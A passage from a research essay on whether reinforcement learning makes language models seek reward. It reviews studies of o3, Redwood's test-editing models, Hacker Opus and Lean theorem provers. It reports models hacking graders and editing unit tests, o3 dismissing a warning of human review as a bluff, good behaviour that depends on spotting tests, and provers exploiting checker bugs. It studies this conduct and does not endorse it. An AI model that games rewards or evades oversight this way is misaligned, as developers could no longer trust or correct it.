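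Late in its reinforcement learning, o3 followed the hint more often than it had earlier, regardless of how the experimenters worded the instructions. As training went on, it increasingly exploited fields with names related to reward, such as "score" and "grade", but it did not exploit fields named "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". This helps to answer Ngo's objection, since a model that merely reacted to any conspicuous field would have exploited those too. The late checkpoint seems to have had a concept that covered several words for reward and excluded their opposites, although it is odd that the concept left out "evaluation".

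The late checkpoint also worked out hints written in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. It sometimes followed a hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned or that the developers did not want it. It also did so when warned that humans would review the reasoning behind any answer that followed a hint, and in some of those cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

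The production version of o3, which had further training, including safety training, followed the hints less than the late checkpoint did. One reader suggested that reinforcement learning had created a drive towards reward, which safety training had then removed or hidden. One of the experimenters replied that the drive was "definitely not completely undone", since o3 still hacks rewards in use and its good behaviour depends partly on recognising when it is being tested.

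The discussion that followed also covered why the model wanted the reward, using Alex Mallen's term *fitness-seekers*. The term extends "reward-seeker" to models that pursue whatever leads training or deployment to favour them. Some might want only a high score on the current episode. Others might want influence over how developers use the model. A *schemer* would use good scores to hide longer-term plans.

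One commenter argued that o3 probably wanted only the score, because a schemer would not reveal itself over a trivial number game. The experimenter answered that nothing in o3's training had penalized it for looking misaligned, and that the model could correctly expect no serious retraining if caught. On that view, a model with longer-term aims might also have learned simply to seek reward. The experimenter thought o3 was unlikely to have a coherent long-term plan, but only because it was not capable enough. Neither the number game nor the contrastive test can resolve the disagreement, because neither shows why a model wants the grader's approval. A better test would change a model's beliefs about what follows from pleasing the grader, for instance by teaching it that the grader's scores no longer affect its future.

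### Training on tests that the model can edit

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them with reinforcement learning on programming problems scored only by unit tests, and both models learned to change the files that contained the tests. One was based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

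The gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing authorities, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This difference matches Redwood Research's independent impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly. The invented documents named OpenAI as the authority, so the small figure for Kimi K2.5 may partly reflect a poor fit with that model.

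The documents contained nothing about editing tests, and a preference for comprehensions is unrelated to cheating, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit test files. This is the clearest evidence that a reward channel models can reach can make them seek reward even in tasks without one.

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues is much weaker evidence about training intensity. It compared the cheating models with the originals, which had received none of the extra training, so the two differ both in the amount of reinforcement learning and in whether the reward could be tampered with. A third version of each model, trained for just as long on the same problems but with locked test files, would have shown how much of the rise came from the loophole.

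### Intensity, ability and the fit of the rewards

The o3 comparison has a similar problem. A later checkpoint has received more updates, which is what the argument from games means by intensity, but it is also better at programming and reasoning and has had more exposure to flawed graders, if the run contained any.

In the reward-gap model, intensity is hard to separate from flawed graders because only the sum of the gaps matters. A thousand updates with a gap of 0.003 and three thousand with a gap of 0.001 both add 3 to the log-odds of reward-seeking. The checkpoints have labels such as "early" and "late" but no count of the updates between them, and Højmark and colleagues do not measure how often the run's graders rewarded something other than the intended task. They note that reward hacking is common when developers train models on coding tasks, and that o3's checkpoints sometimes searched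 for the grading program and read it. It would be surprising if every grader in the run had been accurate and inaccessible to the model.

Better memory could widen the measured gap without any change in motive. Suppose a model follows the grader's taste whenever it remembers the invented documents and ignores it otherwise. If it remembers them in 10% of answers early in training and in 60% later, the gap grows from 10 to 60 points with the same motive. The flat gaps between the other authorities do not rule this out, because a model that is indifferent between users and EU law will show no gap however well it remembers their preferences.

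Højmark and colleagues checked for this. All four checkpoints could recall the invented facts when asked directly, but during the ten misconduct scenarios the late checkpoint mentioned them more often, in about 11% of the answers with the longest reasoning, versus about 1% for the early one. When they counted only answers in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew for every pairing with the grader (probability at least 0.997). That is reassuring, but the filter left very little to compare, since it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each scenario.

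Longer reasoning did not explain the growth either, since the late checkpoint had a larger gap among answers of similar length. The choice of scale did not explain it, because the trend also appeared in raw percentages. One untested explanation is that a better programmer may associate code with graders more readily than with users or executives. A test pitting the grader against Python's official style guide would help show whether that matters.

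These checks make it likely that o3 became more sensitive to its grader, at least when writing code, but they do not show which feature of the training caused the change. To find out, researchers could train four copies of one model, two briefly and two for longer, using an accurate grader for one copy in each pair and a flawed grader for the other. A fifth copy could reach the same ability by imitating good solutions, without any reward. If longer training with accurate graders increased sensitivity but imitation did not, the intensity of the reinforcement learning would be the best explanation.

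Parts of this are already feasible with open models. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, use two versions of the Olmo model that share all their data and differ only in that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. They study awareness of being tested, but the same pair would suit a study of reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, a question the o3 study leaves open.

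### Other models before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI's o3 is one family of models from one developer. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four pairs of open-weight models in which reinforcement learning had produced the second model from the first. They measured specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended.

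In every pair, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited the flaws 32% to 170% more often. A 170% increase would mean going from 10 exploits in 100 attempts to 27. The average increase was about 300% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Programming and mathematics made up much of the models' training, so the effect was largest in settings similar to that training.

Some settings come closer to reward-seeking than others. In one, the model must pass a set of unit tests that includes a wrong one. A model that treats the tests as instructions would try to pass the wrong one even if it never considered reward. In another, a customer service model must send each customer a link for rating its performance. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how much more often the model left out the link with a hostile customer than with a satisfied one. That difference shows sensitivity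 to an expected score, much as the contrastive test does.

Here too, training changed more than one thing. Part of the increase in cheating reflects ability, because some models without reinforcement learning could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also cannot tell whether the trained models learned to exploit flaws during training or only picked up a style of reasoning that leads them to notice flaws.

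Another of their experiments keeps the training fixed and changes only how long a model reasons. All six models with adjustable reasoning effort exploited flaws more often at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models exploited flaws most often, or tied for most often, with no reasoning. Longer reasoning may account for a little of the effect of reinforcement learning, but probably not for a doubling of the exploit rate.

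Anthropic has found signs of grader awareness in its models, according to Højmark and colleagues' summary of its reports. In about 5% of the training episodes it sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model wrote nothing about it. For Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This last result is unusual because it suggests that thinking about the grader helped the model score, as it would with a positive reward gap.

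### Models that did not change

The smallest increase in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study was 32%, for Olmo 3. That model had already been trained on the written reasoning of two other models that had been through reinforcement learning, so some of the effect may have been present before its own reinforcement learning began.

The main negative result also comes from Olmo. During an AI safety course, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the contrastive experiment on checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). If training intensity alone produced reward-seeking in any model with a concept of a grader, Olmo should have shown at least some.

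The failure may have occurred because Olmo had far less reinforcement learning than o3, cleaner rewards, or too little ability to benefit from thinking about graders. The method may also have failed, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before it worked reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the experimenter has not found the right recipe. Testing the method on a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader would help distinguish these two possibilities.

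EleutherAI's difficulty in getting Qwen models to learn to cheat points to the same conclusion. The many-tasks argument assumes that a habit learned on one task transfers to the others, because otherwise a general habit has no advantage over a separate trick for each task. EleutherAI suspects that willingness to cheat transfers poorly in these models.

Together, these results are evidence against the idea that a model with a concept of grading will always become reward-seeking if it gets enough reinforcement learning. They do not show that intense training is harmless, because neither model's training is known to have been comparable to o3's.

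### Everyday behaviour

Most conversations with language models do not look like attempts to please a grader, which is a fair objection to the idea of a model with one overriding goal. A model that sought reward unconditionally might be expected to tailor a recipe or a letter of condolence to an imagined marking scheme, or to stop refusing requests whenever complying seemed likely to score well, but ordinary users rarely see this.

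Reward-seeking can depend on the situation, as the belief-based definition allows. Højmark and colleagues expect it to be strongest on tasks that resemble the model's training. All their measurements come from programming and a few agentic tests, so they are not evidence that it occurs in casual chat.

An Anthropic experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* shows that a model's cheating can be sharply confined to certain kinds of task. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including ones that rewarded cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated readily and inventively on many kinds of graded tasks. On tasks that involved no grading, benchmarks or hacking, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape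 onto the open internet when someone tried to persuade it.

When Anthropic's researchers added a prompt stating that the model would be graded, and made a grader clearly visible in the environment, they could get the model to do things it had refused to do before. A motive that appears only under grading can therefore be absent from everyday use, and a user could still trigger it by making an ordinary request look like a test.

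## Language models trained against exact checkers

Hacker Opus learned from graders that rewarded cheating, and some of o3's graders probably had flaws too, so neither model shows what intense training does to a language model when the grader is accurate. Formal mathematics comes closest to that case, because a program can check every step of a proof, much as the rules of chess determine who won.

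### AlphaProof's training

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A user builds a proof with *tactics*, small programs that change what remains to be proved. A core program, the *kernel*, then checks the finished proof.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that finds proofs in Lean. Before reinforcement learning, its 3-billion-parameter network learned from about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps of human-written Lean proofs. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on.

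The reinforcement learning follows AlphaZero's cycle of search and learning, with some changes:

1. A scheduler picks a statement and randomly asks for a proof or a disproof. Statements that have resisted earlier attempts get a larger search budget.
2. A tree search tries tactics that the network proposes. Lean runs each one, and the search discards those that fail. The network also estimates how many steps remain.
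3. The search continues until it finds a complete proof or disproof or runs out of budget.
4. The network trains on the steps of successful attempts, mixed with 10% human-written steps. Failed attempts do not contribute to the updates.

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits a goal into two parts that need three and seven further tactics, the score from that point is −7, the score of the longer part. AlphaProof has no action for giving up, so it can't avoid further penalties by stopping early.

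This stage ran for about 1 million training steps and took about 80,000 TPU-days. AlphaZero's chess run took about 1,900 TPU-days, mostly on first-generation chips. AlphaProof was therefore trained at least as intensely as the game-playing agents, and it started with far more knowledge than AlphaZero had.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of extra training on variants of each. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. On a held-out set of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, AlphaProof solved 56.1% when allowed 500 TPU-days per problem.

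### Could AlphaProof reach its reward?

AlphaProof's actions were closer to its reward channel than AlphaZero's were, and its developers added safeguards. A tactic is a program that runs inside the software that checks the proof, whereas a chess move cannot affect the program that scores the game.

Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets a user leave a gap in a proof. AlphaProof's environment rejects any tactic that uses it. The environment needs a similar placeholder to check one part of a proof at a time, and Hubert and colleagues restricted access to that placeholder to discourage misuse. A separate run of Lean then rechecks every complete proof and confirms that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

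Hubert and colleagues report no case of AlphaProof exploiting the checker and no test for reward-seeking. The record for game-playing agents is similar. The final check would have denied reward to most false proofs, so training had little opportunity to reinforce cheating. AlphaProof also produces only tactics, so there is no written reasoning that could show an interest in the checker.

### Provers that exploited Lean

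Other provers have found gaps in their checkers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let the "apply?" tactic report success without the kernel checking the resulting theorem in the normal way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese prover from 2025, depended on this bug, two of them from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers reported that the smaller model had exploited the bug.

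The model seems to have learned the trick rather than found it by chance three times. Triggering the bug took an unusual manoeuvre involving the sizes of infinite sets. Jason Rute, a participant in the Lean community's forum, noted that this manoeuvre was common in the smaller model's proofs (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). Reinforcement could produce such a habit without any representation of reward, as selection did with the Q*bert exploit. The pattern does not establish how often the model earned reward for false proofs during training.

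Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that "RL-trained provers will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs cannot support "any", since a prover can exploit only the loopholes it reaches in its attempts. But a language model trained on a lot of Lean code will reach more of them than an agent that starts from random moves.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter prover from the Chinese company Meituan. During reinforcement learning, the prover developed severe reward hacking by exploiting loopholes in the checking process. The team repaired the reward and resumed training from step 80. The repaired process compares the structure of the submitted proof with that of the original statement, to catch proofs that alter the theorem or add invented axioms. Altering the theorem works only if the checker does not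 compare the proof with the statement that the developers supplied.

After the repair, LongCat-Flash-Prover still solved 41.5% of a standard set of Putnam problems, with at most 220 attempts at each. There appear to be no published tests of either prover for reward-seeking. The two cases show that a reward that looks exact can still have a gap, and that a model can find it early in training.

The kernel can fail too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof contained no placeholder, and Lean accepted it, but it relied on a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and that Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

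A bug of that kind is the worst case for a training run. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover that had learned to exploit the bug could "prove" every statement it received. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove statements, which would offer some protection, because finding both a proof and a disproof of the same statement would reveal the bug.

### A proof of the wrong statement

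Even a perfect kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It does not certify that the statement expresses the intended problem, and translation often goes wrong. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A careless translation can therefore make "(a − b) + b = a" false, since a = 2 and b = 3 gives 3. It can also make "a − b is never negative" true, with almost no work needed to prove it, although the claim is false for ordinary subtraction.

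Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used sets of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults, and 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Many of the sets are copies of one another, so these totals do not give an error rate. The researchers found that such faults can raise or lower a prover's reported score.

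Contradictory assumptions make any theorem easy to prove. A thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) describes a wrongly translated problem that another prover, Kimina, failed to solve, but that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved by exploiting the error. Thomas Zhu, who took part in the discussion, suggested that DeepSeek's model might have learned to recognise such errors during reinforcement learning. The proof is legitimate if the task is to prove the formal statement, and a mathematician might give the same one, but it is a reward hack if the task is to solve the original problem.

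AlphaProof's training task was to prove or disprove formal statements, so mistranslating a problem into a formal statement created no reward gap. The translator was right on only 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, but Hubert and colleagues treat an inaccurate statement as a valid exercise in its own right. There would have been a gap if DeepMind had wanted training to produce solutions to the original problems. For the Olympiad itself, experts translated the problems by hand, and two mathematicians judged the finished proofs.

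A reward can be called exact only relative to a stated task. A unit test checks exactly whether a program returns certain outputs, but it is a poor check of whether the program is correct. For this reason, *ProofGate*, an audit method from 2026, separately examines the proof, whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and whether the assumptions are consistent. Proving a given formal statement is one of the few language-model tasks where the reward comes close to matching the task.

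### Correct answers that taught hacking

Checkers of final answers verify less than proof checkers do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that verifiable rewards usually ignore how the model reached its answer, though people often assume such rewards resist hacking. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a careful derivation. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* shows that the unchecked reasoning can matter even when every answer is right.

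Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner used programming problems that came with visible tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by *special-casing*, that is, by returning the expected wrong output for that particular input. The experiment had four steps:

1. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and added that otherwise it would not be rewarded. It special-cased in 28% of its answers.
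2. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks. The final set had only 146 examples, so they could check many by hand, and they removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed.
3. They trained one copy of the model on these answers with the original prompt, and another copy with the encouragement to hack taken out of the prompt.
4. They tested both copies on new problems of the same kind.

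The copy trained with the original prompt hacked less than before, as one would expect. The copy trained with the changed prompt hacked significantly more, although its training included only honest solutions.

The honest answers still showed the influence of the prompt that had produced them. They frequently mentioned test cases, and 20% of the reasoning passages identified one of the tests as wrong. With the encouragement removed, the second copy learned to think about the tests without being asked.

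A hypothetical example shows how this can outweigh the honest endings. Suppose that under the plain prompt a model thinks about the tests in 10% of its answers, and that it hacks in 20% of those and 1% of the rest, for an overall hack rate of 2.9%. Training raises the share of answers that consider the tests to 50%. Because every training example ends honestly, it also cuts the hack rate in those answers from 20% to 10%. The overall hack rate still rises to 5.5%. For a model that already thought about the tests in half its answers, the overall rate would fall from 10.5% to 5.5%.

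The results for other OpenAI models fit this account. Training on the same answers with the changed prompt raised hacking in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates. In every model, the changed prompt led to more hacking than the original. Because the effect transfers between models, it is also unlikely to come only from hidden statistical quirks that GPT-4o-mini passes on to copies of itself.

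One reader objected that the filter might have kept mainly problems that are hard to hack, so that the examples paired talk of hacking with unsuitable problems. Drawing ten answers per problem reduces this bias, because even if the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent answers is honest.

### What the experiment changes

In the reward-gap model, a disposition that earns no extra reward does not spread. That result assumes the language model learns from its own attempts under the prompts it trains on. Azarbal and colleagues broke this assumption by attaching answers from one prompt to another. Their experiment therefore shows that the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning with a matching reward is safe needs a further condition on where the training examples come from, but it is not a counterexample to that claim.

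Developers do not always meet that condition. Meituan's team had an earlier model write worked solutions, kept those that passed verification, and trained the new prover on them before reinforcement learning began. There is no sign that those solutions focused on the checker. If they had, verification would not have filtered them out, because it checks only the proof, not the reasoning around it. This problem is less likely to arise with AlphaProof, since Lean executes everything it produces.

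The experiment was also limited to ordinary training on a small set of examples, from one kind of task and a multiple-choice version of it. It measured hacking but did not test whether the models acted on beliefs about a grader. Azarbal and colleagues write that their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. A commenter on *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* expected that much longer training on the honest answers would eventually push hacking below its starting rate. This is also possible with the invented numbers if the chance of acting on such thoughts keeps falling.

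Another commenter separated two claims that Turner's interpretation combines. The first, that training on a written line of reasoning makes the model more likely to write it again, is clearly true. The second, that training also strengthens the hidden computation that produced the answer, is less certain, because an update favours whatever change most easily makes the same words more likely. The experiment tests the first claim, but a motive that never appears in the text would fall under the second.

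### The study that would count most

The most informative result would come from a long run with verified rewards, with measurements of reward-seeking at several points along the way. The o3 study has the measurements but not the verified rewards, and AlphaProof has the verified rewards but not the measurements. A combined study could work as follows:

1. Start from a general language model that already understands what a grader is, and confirm that the contrastive-belief test detects reward-seeking in a copy deliberately trained to please its grader.
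2. Train the model to prove or disprove formal statements, with a current version of Lean running where the model cannot alter it. Include other tasks with exact checks, such as chess and logic puzzles, so that a general habit of thinking about graders has a chance to pay off.
3. Recheck every rewarded proof with a second, independently written checker.
4. Save the model at the start and after 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million updates, and run the contrastive-belief test on each version.
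5. Repeat the run with a version of Lean that still has the "apply?" bug.

The rechecking matters because, in the reward-gap model with a step size of 1, even a gap of 0.00001 raises the log-odds of reward-seeking by 10 over 1 million updates. One false proof in 100,000 attempts could produce such a gap. Showing with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below one in a million would require rechecking about 3 million randomly chosen proofs and finding no faults. A short run or a small audit could therefore easily miss the problem.

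The test should cover ordinary programming and office tasks as well as proofs, because a prover that uses the tactics its checker favors might do so only in Lean. The researchers would also need to test how well each version remembers the implanted beliefs, since recall of those beliefs complicated the o3 measurements.

If sensitivity to the grader rose steadily in the run with the accurate checker, that would be strong evidence against the intermediate claim, even if the model never cheated. The imitation-trained copy suggested for the o3 question would help here too. If sensitivity stayed flat with the accurate checker but rose in the run with the bug, reward quality would be the better explanation. Flat results in both runs would be harder to interpret, because the prover might never have found the bug. The researchers would have to check how many false proofs had earned reward before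 drawing any conclusion.
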